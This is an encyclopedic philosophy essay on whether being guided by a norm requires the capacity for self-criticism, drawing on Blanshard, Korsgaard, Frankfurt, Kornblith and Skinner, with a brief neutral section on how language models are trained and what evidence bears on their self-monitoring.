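# Self-Consciousness as a Criterion of Rational Agency: Self-Criticism, Norms and AI Self-Monitoring

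## What it is to be guided by a norm

A norm is a standard by which a belief, an inference or an action counts as correct or mistaken. Arithmetic supplies norms for adding, logic for drawing conclusions, and law and morality for conduct. Many things behave as a norm requires without taking notice of it, and philosophers disagree about what more a being must do to be guided by the norm. One answer, attributed to the American rationalist philosopher Brand Blanshard (1892–1987), is that standing back from one's own conduct, having norms and acting from principle go together. On this view, a reasoner that cannot criticise its own behaviour may do everything a norm requires without being guided by it. The question is whether this answer is right, and what it implies for animals, people and AI systems that report on or revise their own work.

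### Three ways of getting a sum right

Someone adding 47, 38 and 16 by the school method gets 21 for the units, writes 1 and carries 2. The tens, with the carried 2, come to 10, so the total is 101. A pocket calculator also displays 101. It displays the right total for any column that fits on its screen, but no part of it registers whether a total is right.

A clerk, whom we can call the correcting clerk, adds the same column on paper and carries 1 where he should have carried 2. As he writes 91, he sees the wrong digit, crosses it out, writes 2 and goes on to the next column. His attention stays on the figures, and he has no thought about himself. If he thinks anything, it is that the digit should be a 2.

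His colleague, the questioning clerk, has made that slip three times in a week. She asks whether carrying in her head is a sound way to add at the end of a long day, decides it is not, and from then on writes the carried digits above the column.

The calculator shows conformity, which is behaviour that matches a norm, whatever produces the behaviour. The correcting clerk fixes an error in the task. The questioning clerk engages in self-criticism, in which she judges her own reasoning against a norm and her judgement can change how she reasons. The dispute is about norm guidance, which is behaving as a norm requires because the norm requires it. The reflection requirement is the thesis that only a being capable of self-criticism can be guided by a norm.

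Almost everyone agrees that conforming to a norm is not enough to be guided by it. A planet conforms to the law of gravitation, but nobody supposes that the law guides it. If the planet strayed, astronomers would look for an unseen body or amend the law, whereas if a clerk gets a sum wrong, the clerk has made a mistake and arithmetic stays as it was. A calculator is a little closer to being guided than a planet is, since its display can be wrong, but the standard it fails to meet belongs to the people who built it and use it.

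The second reason, which matters more for machines, is that a record of correct answers, however long, doesn't show what produced them. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine distinguished between a rule that fits behavior, which describes it truly, and a rule that guides behavior, which helps cause it. He imagined two systems of grammar that yield exactly the same infinite set of English sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English by the first system, and boys in another learn it by the second. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers but, some schoolwork aside, guide none of them. Similarly, a calculator that works in binary and one that looks up totals in a stored table could show identical displays for years.

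C. D. Broad's distinction between acting in accordance with a principle, on a principle and for a principle helps explain what it means to act because of a norm. He draws it in *Kant*, a chapter of his *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930). Someone who helps a man in distress because the sight makes him uncomfortable may act in accordance with a principle of charity, but only by luck. A member of a charitable society who examines a stranger's case, finds that it falls under a rule he accepts and gives relief acts on the principle, and would treat any similar case in the same way. To act for the principle, he must also accept it on its own merits and not as a means to something else. Norm guidance doesn't require this last condition, which belongs to Kant's theory of right action, since a clerk who keeps accurate books only to keep his job still follows the rules of arithmetic.

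Broad also considered mixed motives. Suppose the clerk wants to get an accurate total, please his supervisor and go home. On Broad's reading, Kant requires only that the principle would have been sufficient without the other factors. This test is causal and does not require reflection. Yet Broad's example of acting on principle is an articulate man who analyses the case and could state his reason in general terms. Much of the dispute among philosophers is about whether being articulate is essential to acting on principle or merely typical of it.

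The correcting clerk is therefore the contested case. In his favour, he acts on a wrong digit because it is wrong, and he would do the same in columns he has never seen. Hilary Kornblith, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017), argues that people sometimes reflect on their beliefs when responding to evidence but do not need to, and that animals that never reflect also revise their beliefs. Against the clerk, an engineer could add a second circuit to the calculator that recomputes each total and overwrites any that does not match. The calculator would then correct errors in its task, but few people would say that arithmetic guides it. Anyone who thinks that arithmetic guides the correcting clerk has to explain what he has that the circuit lacks, without appealing to thoughts about himself. An obvious candidate is that he understands why the digit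 should be a 2.

The engineer example also raises a problem for defenders of the reflection requirement. The engineer could build a third circuit that counts the mismatches and switches to a slower way of adding once they pass some threshold. From outside, this would look rather like what the questioning clerk did, so defenders need to explain why she is criticising herself and the circuit is not. They usually answer that she thinks of the faulty method as hers.

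### Self-consciousness and what resembles it

Self-consciousness is the capacity to think of one's own states and acts as one's own. It takes more than thinking about something that happens to be oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stopping only when he realises that he is that shopper. Suppose, similarly, that the questioning clerk comes across an unsigned page from last year and concludes that whoever added it up is bad at carrying digits. If the page is hers, she has criticised her own reasoning, but she will not change her habits until she recognises the handwriting as her own.

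Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think philosophers have made too much of such cases. On their view, the shopper case shows only that explanations of action depend on how a person thinks of a thing, whether that thing is oneself or anything else. Their objection bears on whether first-person thought is special. Even if they are right, a criticism makes no difference to the clerk's own adding until she connects it with herself.

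Phenomenal consciousness, by contrast, consists in having experiences that feel like something, such as the clerk's headache. Blanshard, in *The Idea of Reason in Western Thought*, a chapter of *Reason and Analysis* (1962), took it as beyond sensible doubt that animals feel fear, hunger, pleasure and pain. He also argued that a dog that drops its bone for the more inviting one in the water has made a mistake. Since only a judgement can be mistaken, he concluded that the dog in some sense judges and thinks, though he held that reason is something different.

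Some theories tie the two kinds of consciousness together. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if its subject represents itself as being in that state, so every creature with feelings would be self-conscious to some degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these theories as far from established, and one standing objection is that they fit infants and animals badly. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition use the word even more broadly. The encyclopedia's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* explains that, for them, all experience includes a minimal self-consciousness because it comes to the subject as the subject's own. In that sense a dog in pain is self-conscious. A reflection requirement that used this sense would exclude hardly any creature that feels, so the requirement is only interesting in the more demanding sense.

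The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats self-consciousness as a form of consciousness, so nothing can be self-conscious without being conscious. That usage would exclude an unfeeling machine before anyone had examined it. When the question includes machines, it is better to define self-consciousness as a capacity for a certain kind of thought, which leaves open whether it requires feeling.

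Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own mental processes, with or without concepts of them. A clerk who feels uneasy about a total before he has found an error is monitoring his own adding, whether or not he thinks that he is uncertain. Proust (2019) calls this "procedural" metacognition and argues that it involves no representation of one's mental states as mental. Researchers look for it by letting an animal decline a difficult trial in return for a smaller reward. The relation between metacognition and phenomenal consciousness is contested. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, starts from the fact that some of his colleagues think either can occur without the other. For the reflection requirement, the important difference is between sensing that something is wrong and judging that one's method is unsound. Unease can make the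 clerk slow down, but unease alone does not give him a standard for assessing how he adds.

The best-known test in this area is mirror self-recognition, which Gordon Gallup devised in 1970. He marked the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees in a spot they could not see directly, and found that they touched the mark when they later saw their reflection. Most human children do the same by the age of two. Schilhab (2017), in *Mirror self-recognition*, notes that comparative psychologists have used the test to sort conscious from non-conscious species, which is different from testing for self-consciousness. Cecilia Heyes has argued that an animal can pass merely by distinguishing feedback about its own body from other sensory input. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is also unsettled whether those who pass are aware of themselves as subjects with a perspective on the world.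 Even on the most generous reading, a clerk who sees ink on his forehead and wipes it off has learned something about his face, which does not show that he can ask whether his way of carrying in addition is sound.

Introspection is reporting an internal state by a process that depends on that state, as opposed to inferring it from behaviour or general knowledge. If asked how he reached 101, the correcting clerk will probably say that he carried the 2. He may be reporting what happened in his head, or he may be saying what anyone taught the school method would say. If he actually remembered the total from yesterday, his answer is a confabulation, a sincere but false account of why he did something. Self-criticism is possible with little introspection. For example, the questioning clerk could have learned everything she needed from a week of her own crossed-out totals.

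### Being able to reflect and actually reflecting

On a strict version of the reflection requirement, a norm guides an act only if the agent reflects on that occasion. Few people could meet this requirement. The questioning clerk adds hundreds of columns in a week and thinks about her method once, and it would be odd to conclude that arithmetic guided her only then. An agent can also reflect well or badly, so the strict version may require a further reflection to guide each one. This regress also troubles accounts of rule-following.

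Most defenders therefore require only a capacity. Tyler Burge writes, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that some of a critical reasoner's mental acts and states "must be knowledgeably reviewable", which means the reasoner must be able to review them but need not actually do so. Kant similarly says only that the "I think" must be able to accompany all one's representations.

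The verdict on the correcting clerk now depends on whether he could question his method. If he is an ordinary adult who would examine it if his supervisor showed him a week of mistakes, arithmetic guides him even while he thinks only of digits. Now imagine a creature that repairs digits by the same steps but could never question its method. The capacity version says that arithmetic does not guide the creature. An opponent will ask how an ability the clerk did not use this morning can make what he did so different from what the creature did. The natural reply is that the ability matters even when unused, because the clerk would drop his method if he found it unsound. He therefore keeps it partly because he has not found it unsound, and nothing similar is true of the creature. One central question is whether a fact about what the clerk would do is enough to change the character of what he does.

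The choice of version also determines which observations count as evidence. Someone who acts well without reflecting is a counterexample to the strict version but not to the capacity version. Only a being that is guided by a norm despite wholly lacking the capacity would refute the capacity version. It is also hard to show that a subject lacks a capacity. One clear success is good evidence that the subject has it, but repeated failures may mean only that the subject was tired or misunderstood the task.

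### Language models, and the kinds of evidence

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a program built around a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. It writes by selecting a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it on prediction, running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting the numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Then they train it on reward. A person, another model or an automatic check (of whether a sum is right, for example) grades the model's answers, and the developers adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. This reasoning can affect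 the answer, because each new fragment depends on the text so far, but it may or may not accurately describe how the network arrived at the answer. Grading in both kinds of training is ordinarily based on the output text, so training selects for output that fits a norm, in Quine's sense, without settling what guides the model to produce it.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions about norm guidance. Philosophical argument can show what an account of guidance commits its holder to, and whether the reflection requirement survives cases like the correcting clerk, but not which creatures have which capacities. Experiments on animals and young children can show whether error correction and metacognition occur without any sign of self-criticism. Experiments on adults can show how often people describe their own reasoning accurately, and so what standard is fair to set for anything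 else. With AI systems, researchers can test whether a model improves its answers by revising them when nobody has told it they were wrong, and whether its reports about itself depend on the states they describe. The behavior of deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, bears on whether a rule that a system can state affects what it does. None of this empirical evidence can establish norm guidance by itself, because what counts as norm guidance depends on which account of it is correct.

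## What Blanshard claimed about self-criticism and norms

Blanshard was a professor at Yale, and *Brand Blanshard*, a short biography from the Gifford Lectures, describes him as best known for defending rationalism. For him that meant, roughly, that reason can discover how the world fits together and can also govern how people live. The claim about norms attributed to him comes without a source passage, so its wording should not be read as a quotation. It does not appear in two chapters where he compares animal and human conduct at length, *Human Nature and Goodness* in his book *Reason and Goodness* and *Human Nature and Its Values* in *Reason and Belief*. Those chapters do contain much of what a defender of the claim would need, and also some points against it.

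### Taking the claim apart

The claim combines at least three conditionals:

- Guidance requires standing back: a norm can guide only a being that can stand back from its own conduct.
- Standing back requires a norm: a being that stands back from its conduct must have some norm to judge it by.
- A norm brings principle: a being that has a norm has the power to act on principle.

The argument depends on the reflection requirement, the claim that guidance requires standing back. The other two conditionals only describe what comes with standing back and with having a norm. Someone could accept both and still hold that arithmetic guides a creature that corrects wrong digits but could never question its method.

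The claim that standing back requires a norm seems trivial. A clerk might watch a film of himself adding numbers, out of idle curiosity, and observe his conduct without criticising it. Once he finds fault with it, he is using a standard, because a fault is a failure to meet one. Blanshard made the same point in *Human Nature and Goodness*, describing criticism as the application of standards. He added that these standards may be only implicit, which causes problems later.

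Whether having a norm brings the power to act on principle depends on what having a norm means. A calculator's display can be right or wrong by the norms of arithmetic, but the calculator has no such power. The claim that norms bring this power is more plausible if having a norm means accepting it as a standard for one's own conduct, but Blanshard supplied a possible counterexample even to that version. In *The Rational Temper*, another chapter of *Reason and Goodness*, he quotes a verdict that the poet Coleridge could imagine wisdom but could not apply it. Blanshard declined to call such a person rational, but that only settles how to use the word, and Coleridge still had his norms. A defender can reply that Coleridge had the power to act on them and failed to use it, though it is hard to distinguish a power that someone never uses from one he lacks.

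The word "norm" also changes meaning between the conditionals. Blanshard argued that even trial and error implies a standard, since nothing would count as an error without one. He was writing about human inquiry, but the remark seems to fit one of his own examples, a chick that tastes a piece of bitter orange peel among its wheat and eyes the next piece with suspicion. If having an implicit standard counts as having a norm, then anyone who criticises himself has a norm, but so does the chick, and nobody thinks the chick can act on principle. If having a norm instead means being able to state it, the link with principle becomes plausible, but the seemingly trivial conditional that anyone who criticises himself has a norm becomes false, because people can criticise themselves by standards they cannot state. All three conditionals can be true together only if having a norm means something in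 between, perhaps being able to recognise that a case falls short of a standard without being able to state the standard.

### Animal purpose and rational purpose

Blanshard's account of animals gives one reason to think that guidance requires standing back. In *Human Nature and Goodness*, he defines an impulse as a felt tendency towards some course of behaviour, an instinct as such an urge rooted in the organism's inborn structure, and a desire as an urge together with a consciousness of its end. He thought that animals act from impulse and instinct but apparently never from desire in the full sense. He uses slightly different terms in *Human Nature and Its Values*, where he says that a low form of desire steers the chick. He reserves the word "purpose" for someone who holds an absent end in view and orders present impulses to suit it, as an athlete in training does.

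In both chapters, Blanshard claimed that animals can think only about what their senses present to them. A dog recognises its master's shoes or voice as signs of him, and it may mope when he is away. But according to Blanshard, it cannot think about him unless a sight, sound or smell prompts the thought. An animal in a cage claws at the lock, while a man in its place can work out what would follow if he tried one thing or another. Blanshard called thoughts that need no sensory prompt "free ideas".

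Standing back from one's conduct seems to require free ideas. The questioning clerk, who gave up carrying digits in her head, had to connect mistakes made on different days and consider a method she was not yet using. A creature that could think only about the column in front of it might react to a wrong digit, but it could not review a way of adding, so it could not criticise itself. This leaves open whether a norm guides the creature, which is the point in dispute.

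Blanshard did not make the boundary absolute. In *The Nature of Thought* (1939), he granted that animals sometimes think of what is absent, but said they do so too rarely and unsteadily to affect the rule. He relied on what careful observers seemed to agree about, so this part of his case depends on the results of animal experiments.

*Religion and Rationalism*, a later chapter of *Reason and Belief*, describes what thought does for human conduct. Blanshard says that animal purpose operates only when impulse or bodily need pushes it, and that thought adds length, breadth and coherence. Length is the ordering of life by what is remote in time, as in providing for old age or leaving money in trust for a hospital. He admits that the squirrel storing nuts looks like an exception. Breadth is the ability to consider many interests together. A squirrel offered a nut comes forward, turns back, comes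 a little nearer and finally bolts, as hunger and fear take turns. A man looking for a house can plan for seven interests at once: bookshelves, oil heat, a playroom, a room for a piano, and a church, a supermarket and a golf course nearby.

Coherence concerns how purposes relate to one another. A wish for an expensive car may conflict with a desire to feed one's family, whereas love of golf and love of health may support each other. Blanshard extended the idea to other people, since it would be inconsistent to count an experience as good in oneself but deny that it is good in someone else.

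Of these three, coherence is most closely connected with self-criticism. The house-hunter can plan years ahead and weigh seven interests while thinking only about houses, but a man who sees that the car would leave his family short is thinking about his own aims. He judges them by a standard of consistency and may give one up.

The passage in *Religion and Rationalism* closest to the attributed claim is about conflicts between impulses. Blanshard writes that the only competent government of impulse is one that can draw rules from past experience, apply them to the present case and, if necessary, suspend them for the sake of a greater good. A person may apply a rule without reflection, but has to assess the rule itself to suspend it for a good reason. However, Blanshard was asking what governs impulse competently. A person who governs himself badly without reason may still be guided by something.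 Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, comes nearer to the stronger claim when she denies that non-rational animals can be moved by the thought that they ought to do something.

### How much a rational person leaves to habit

Blanshard did not think that a rational person reflects all the time. *The Rational Temper* places the rational man between two extremes. One is a man who lives by no principle and drinks, diets, exercises or takes up philosophy as his mood suggests. The other is a cold schemer who calculates everything and cares for little. Blanshard also considers the complaint that anyone who stops to weigh consequences will lose all spontaneity and perhaps never act. He concedes that this happens, citing the mathematician Laplace, whom Napoleon made a minister and had to remove within six weeks.

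Blanshard answers that a reasonable person knows when reasoning would defeat its own purpose. He agrees with John Stuart Mill that well-tested rules already cover most choices, so working everything out afresh would be unreasonable. He also attributes to William James the view that the rational man leaves most of his life to habit, which frees his intelligence for the rest. On this view, reason sets the main direction of a life but acts on everyday details only as "a gentle pressure toward ends reflectively determined".

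This fits a capacity version of the reflection requirement far better than a strict one. But Blanshard's wording suggests that the rational man has at some point decided what to leave to habit, and the correcting clerk probably never made that decision about carrying, which a teacher drilled into him when he was seven. Mill's point adds to the difficulty, since a well-tested rule gets its authority mostly from other people's experience. If the clerk's habit is to count as rational, it must be because he would reconsider it if it began to fail, not because he once approved it. A capacity version also needs to explain what the gentle pressure consists of while nobody is reflecting, which Blanshard does not do.

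### The debate with Skinner

A capacity for reflection can matter to conduct only if reflection changes what people do. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, a leading behaviourist, denied that it does. Behaviourism holds that psychologists can study the mind adequately by studying the behaviour of the body. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Blanshard (1967) debated Skinner and raised three objections: that consciousness is real and distinct from physical change, that denying it conflicts with science, and that denying its influence makes nonsense of practical life.

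Blanshard borrowed Descartes's argument that consciousness is real because to doubt whether one is conscious is already to be conscious. He also argued that a toothache can't be a movement of matter, since it has no direction or speed, and no movement can be excruciating. He thought a behaviourist who accepts cocaine from the dentist is trying to avoid the pain, whatever his theory implies. Blanshard also asked where a behaviourist could put a mental image of Einstein's face, since no surgeon will find it in the head and no physicist will admit it into the space outside.

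Blanshard's objection from practical life bears most directly on norms. If conscious purposes never affect behaviour, then Newton's ideas of gravitation made no difference to what he wrote, and nobody has ever done anything because they saw it as their duty. On this reading of behaviourism, norms would never guide behaviour. Blanshard said that this consequence put the burden of proof on Skinner, but he did not claim that it refuted him.

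Skinner accepted that ideas, motives and feelings play no part in determining conduct, but he denied ignoring them because nobody can observe them. He said that private events exist and are physical like everything else, but that they do not explain behaviour. A hungry pigeon pecks a coloured disk because pecking has brought it food before, and saying that the pigeon knows food will come adds nothing. Skinner likewise held that the thoughts Newton kept to himself did not cause the ones Newton wrote down. He would explain both by Newton's surroundings and history.

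In this reply he used the phrase "behaving about behaving" to describe scientists, who produce more behaviour as they study behaviour. He remarked that the puzzles this raises have counterparts in "thinking about thinking". He did not say that the two are identical, but he treated thinking as one more physical process in an organism, and that view easily extends to regarding self-criticism as behaviour directed at other behaviour.

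That step alone would do the claim little harm, because a defender could restate the reflection requirement in Skinner's vocabulary. When the questioning clerk asks whether carrying in her head is sound, her asking is behavior about her other behavior, and a creature either can or cannot do this.

The problem comes from Skinner's view of causes. Discussing Hitler's hatred and orders, he said that no part of the pattern caused any other part and that events in Hitler's past had produced the whole. If the same is true of the clerk, a week of crossed-out totals produced both her verdict on her method and her new habit of writing the carried digits above the column, and the verdict did not cause the habit. Her judgement then cannot change how she reasons, so what she did was not self-criticism. The same would go for everyone, so the reflection requirement would be only vacuously true, because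 norms would guide nobody.

Blanshard replied that leaving a link out of a causal explanation does not remove it from the chain of causes. Each chug of a car's engine has earlier causes, but it does not follow that the car could run without an engine. The reply works against any argument from prediction. Even if Skinner could predict the clerk's new habit from her history, that history might have changed her habit through her verdict. To show that such inner links exist, Blanshard appealed to direct awareness. He was aware, as he wrote, of thinking about behaviourism in order to criticise it. This is weaker support, because someone can be aware of having a purpose and be wrong about whether it causes his actions. Skinner gave a reason for caution. People can teach a child the names of colours because they can see the colours too, but they teach words like "guessing" and "believing" less reliably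 because they cannot see which the child is doing.

Skinner's account also has a gap about norms. It can explain why a clerk gives one answer rather than another by citing the answers other people have rewarded. But a supervisor who always praised 91 as the total of 47, 38 and 16 would train his clerks to write 91, and they would all be wrong. Blanshard complained in his closing remarks that Skinner had said nothing about values, and the complaint applies equally to correctness.

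Blanshard argued both that conscious states are not physical and that they affect what people do. The claim about norms depends only on judgements affecting conduct. Someone who thinks the clerk's verdict is an event in her brain can still hold that it changed her habits. Blanshard would not have welcomed this separation. He contrasted the wisdom that Spinoza prized, which he took to be conscious insight, with a cartoon computer that prints out "Cogito ergo sum". On that view, an unconscious machine would lack wisdom however well it criticised its own output, because it would lack phenomenal consciousness, which is not part of any of the three conditionals.

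### Standards at work out of view

Blanshard's own account of thinking challenges the claim more than Skinner does. In 1941 he questioned whether everything mental is conscious, and he told of a friend who went to bed with a geometry problem unsolved and in the morning found the proof on his bedside table, in his own handwriting. The friend concluded that he had written it in his sleep. One anecdote proves little, but it illustrates Blanshard's general view that thought can follow a logical pattern the thinker is not conscious of.

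*Human Nature and Goodness* gives more ordinary cases. A poet starting a poem does not know what it will be, yet he may reject unsuitable material with a sure sense of his purpose. The philosopher G. E. Moore handed out evangelical tracts as a boy and later lost the beliefs behind them. Blanshard suspected that new knowledge had gradually undermined these beliefs until they collapsed, perhaps without any explicit reflection, rather than refuting them one by one. If Blanshard was right about these cases, a standard can direct a person's thinking even when the person is not attending to it at all.

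All this is compatible with a capacity version of the reflection requirement, because these people could all reflect on what they had done. The friend could check his proof in the morning, and a poet can go back over a draft. According to Blanshard, Beethoven revised one passage of *Fidelio* nineteen times and ended by trying the first version again. It is less clear that the capacity to reflect explains anything. The friend's proof came out right because some grasp of geometry was at work while he slept, and his ability to check it later seems to have contributed nothing.

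The capacity version does not help with Blanshard's belief that thought develops continuously. He held that a single intelligence pursues the same end from the first judgements of perception to the most ambitious philosophy, and that thought contains its own criterion. In *Human Nature and Its Values*, a child who has found sugar sweet takes some salt to be sweet too, and gets a shock. Blanshard concludes that the child, like the dog that dropped its bone, must have judged, though it used no words. A child too young to question its own conduct therefore already applies an implicit standard. A defender might say that the child counts because it will acquire the capacity later, but this does not cover the dog, which never will.

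Blanshard could say that an implicit standard guides the dog too, but then the dog is guided without being capable of self-criticism, and the reflection requirement is false. If he says that no such standard guides the dog, he needs to explain why one guided the sleeping geometer. The obvious difference is that the geometer can wake up and check his work. But the reflection requirement is the claim that this difference matters, so he can't use the difference to argue for the requirement. The answer that best suits his belief in continuity is that guidance comes in degrees, with the dog near the bottom and the questioning clerk much higher. Norms would then guide a being more fully if it could criticize itself, but no kind of guidance would require self-criticism.

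## Arguments from action: whether acting for reasons requires reflection

If guidance by norms comes in degrees, a creature that cannot criticise itself may still be guided by them a little. Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian philosopher, gives the best-known argument that self-consciousness makes a difference in kind. Her argument is about action, particularly what happens when someone becomes aware of wanting something.

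### Korsgaard on stepping back from an impulse

Korsgaard defended this argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). It starts from people's ability to attend to their own perceptions and desires as well as to the world. She doesn't think this ability lets them know their own minds with certainty, or any better than they know other things. A lower animal, as she describes it, attends only to the world. It believes what it perceives and sets out to do what it wants.

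Suppose that the questioning clerk wants to copy last week's total instead of adding the column. Once she notices this desire, it no longer settles what she will do, because she can ask whether it is a good reason to copy. She cannot answer by appealing to the desire itself, since that is what she is questioning, or to a second desire, such as the wish to avoid a row with her supervisor, since she can question that too. Korsgaard concludes that only a principle, a general rule about which desires to act on, can end the questioning. The clerk has to adopt the principle as her own, because if someone else tried to impose it, she could ask why she should obey them.

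Adopting a principle goes with a conception of who one is, which Korsgaard calls a practical identity. If the clerk thinks of herself as an honest bookkeeper, she cannot fake a total and still be that person. The principle need not be good. Someone who acts on whatever she wants at the moment has also adopted a principle, since she treats each passing desire as a reason.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard, Thomas Nagel asks why the reflective self has to decide anything. The clerk can notice that she is mortal without facing a decision, so being aware of a fact about oneself does not always raise a practical question. The most likely answer is that the clerk has to do something about the column, and once she is aware of the desire to copy, giving in to it is also a decision. That seems right for someone who is aware of the desire at the time.

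A larger gap is that the argument, even if every step holds, shows only that a being that stands back from its impulses needs norms, whereas the reflection requirement is the converse. Korsgaard connects the two by treating norms as answers to a question that only self-conscious beings face. But the correcting clerk seems to act on the right answer without asking the question. To exclude a creature that could act only in this way, Korsgaard needs a further argument that nothing guides a being for which the question cannot arise.

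Korsgaard imagines a man who has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His belief that there is a pencil sharpener in front of him and his desire for a drink cause his action, but he is plainly not acting rationally. Korsgaard says he would be no more rational if the conditioning had happened to produce the right habit, so that he put his coins in drinks machines. He would still not recognize for himself how the belief and the desire bear on each other, and in her view that recognition has to be what moves him.

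The example shows that a person can have a suitable belief and desire that cause his action and still not act for a reason. It is less clear that the man lacks reflection. If he understood that the machine sells drinks and pencil sharpeners do not, and kept his coins in his pocket when the machine was empty, he would have most of what was missing, and he would have got it by thinking about machines, without thinking about his own mind.

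In *Facing the Animal You See in the Mirror*, Korsgaard (2009) accepts that intelligence, emotion and social ability vary by degrees between species, and grants animals simple kinds of self-consciousness. A tiger that stays downwind of its prey locates itself in physical space, and an animal that makes a gesture of submission locates itself in social space. People can also locate themselves among their own thoughts and see the grounds on which they are about to act. Animals act too, but on her view instinct, desire, emotion and attachment govern what they do. People can evaluate these influences, so a conception of what they ought to do can govern their actions instead.

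Korsgaard says in a note that animals come nearest to morality when they learn to hold back from something they want because a dominant animal is present. Such an animal, she says, has learned a thought very like "I am not supposed to do that." She treats this as a stage before morality, but it is hard to fit with a sharp boundary, since the thought as she words it is already about a norm.

In her lecture, she requires only a capacity to evaluate one's grounds. In another note to it, she makes the stricter claim that the grounds of an action count as reasons only once the agent has endorsed them in reflection. Taken literally, this would mean that the clerk who corrected the digit had no reason to change it, since he probably never endorsed his way of adding.

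### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reached a related view by asking what distinguishes persons from other creatures with minds. Many animals have first-order desires, such as the desire to eat or to run. People also have second-order desires, or desires about their desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want to smoke. The most important are what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

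Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire. If he takes the drug anyway, his will is not the one he wants, so it is not free. The other addict has the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls such a being a wanton, and he thinks animals and very young children are wantons too.

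Someone could build a reflection requirement on this hierarchy by holding that a norm guides a being only if the being wants the norm to govern its desires. The standard objection, which Gary Watson pressed, is that a second-order desire is just another desire. The unwilling addict may want to be rid of his craving only because he is afraid of his mother, and may wish he were less afraid of her. It is hard to see why a desire should have authority over another merely because it is higher-order. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support too.

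Frankfurt first replied that a person can identify decisively with one of his desires, and that this commitment leaves no further question for higher-order desires to settle. He later compared it to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same answer twice may stop because he is confident that further checks would agree, rather than because he is bored. Later still, Frankfurt described the person as wholehearted, meaning that he is not divided about which desires to endorse and has no urge to change them.

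The comparison shows that there can be a good reason to stop. But confidence in a sum is justified because the method of adding is sound, while a person can be wholehearted about a foolish or cruel desire. Frankfurt could accept this, because he was not trying to say which desires are justified. T. M. Scanlon separates two questions: what control a person needs over an attitude to be morally responsible for it, and what makes an attitude fully the person's own. Whether a norm guides someone is a third question.

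Frankfurt's wanton has no view about which of his desires should move him to act, but Frankfurt allowed that he may reason about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict might work out which dealer is selling on a Sunday, discover that he has misread the bus timetable and take another bus. Norms of reasoning about means and ends seem to guide him even though he doesn't evaluate his desires. Korsgaard would reply that no human being could be like this, because a person who acts on every passing desire is treating each one as a reason. Her reply does not apply to animals, since she agrees that they are wantons.

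### Kornblith on trusting reflection

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) argues against all views that give reflection this kind of importance. Kornblith uses "reflection" to mean thinking about one's own first-order mental states in a first-person way. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, traces the emphasis on reflection from Plato and Aristotle through Descartes and Kant to Frankfurt and Korsgaard, and describes Kornblith's target as a chronic tendency to exaggerate what reflection does.

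He has a logical objection and an empirical one. Philosophers turn to reflection because ordinary beliefs and desires can simply happen to people, and may be biased or mistaken. But a verdict reached by reflection is also a mental state, and the same is true of it. If the original belief needed reflective approval, the verdict needs it too, and so does the verdict on the verdict. If the first verdict can do without approval, it is unclear why the original belief could not. The empirical objection is that psychologists have found people to be poor judges of why they believe and do things, so reflection often misses the errors it was supposed to catch.

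Some critics of the book reply that Kornblith has treated reflection as a kind of observation. Someone who asks "What do I believe?" wants a report, which may be wrong, but someone who asks "What should I believe?" is making up her mind. Normally, when she concludes that she should believe something, she thereby believes it, so her conclusion cannot misreport the belief it creates. These critics discuss a nervous flyer who has studied the accident figures and sincerely concludes that flying is safe, but clutches a stranger's hand at take-off. They say that she has two contradictory beliefs, one that her reflection produced and one that it failed to remove.

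This answers the charge that people misreport what they think, but people can also make up their minds badly. It also leaves the logical objection largely unanswered, because bias can affect a conclusion about what to believe just as it can affect the belief itself. Ambardekar, in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies differently to the empirical objection. He accepts Kornblith's facts for the sake of argument but says they concern people reflecting alone, and that Kornblith neglects reflection with others. The questioning clerk, for example, might never have noticed her repeated slip if a colleague had not gone over the pages with her.

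Unreliability is less damaging to the reflection requirement than to theories of knowledge. Self-criticism could be fallible and still necessary for norm guidance, just as eyesight is fallible but necessary for seeing. The logical objection is more damaging. Korsgaard thought that something was missing when a belief and a desire merely operate in a person. Kornblith argues that adding another mental state does not supply what is missing, because that state may also merely operate in the person.

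### The regress of deliberation

Peter Railton raises this problem for the recognition that Korsgaard requires. Suppose a woman wants more satisfying work and believes that a new job would provide it. If the belief and desire simply cause her to start looking, Korsgaard would compare her to the conditioned man. So Korsgaard adds that the woman must recognise them as a reason and act from that recognition. But her upbringing might have caused the recognition as blindly as conditioning caused the man's habit. Requiring her to recognise that her recognition was well founded doesn't solve the problem, because this further recognition might have been caused in the same way.

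Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder start from the fact that deliberating is itself an action. People deliberate for reasons, for example because a decision matters and there is still time to think. If every act done for a reason needed an earlier act of deliberation, that deliberation would need another before it, and nobody could begin. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary, and that ordinary deliberation depends on these processes.

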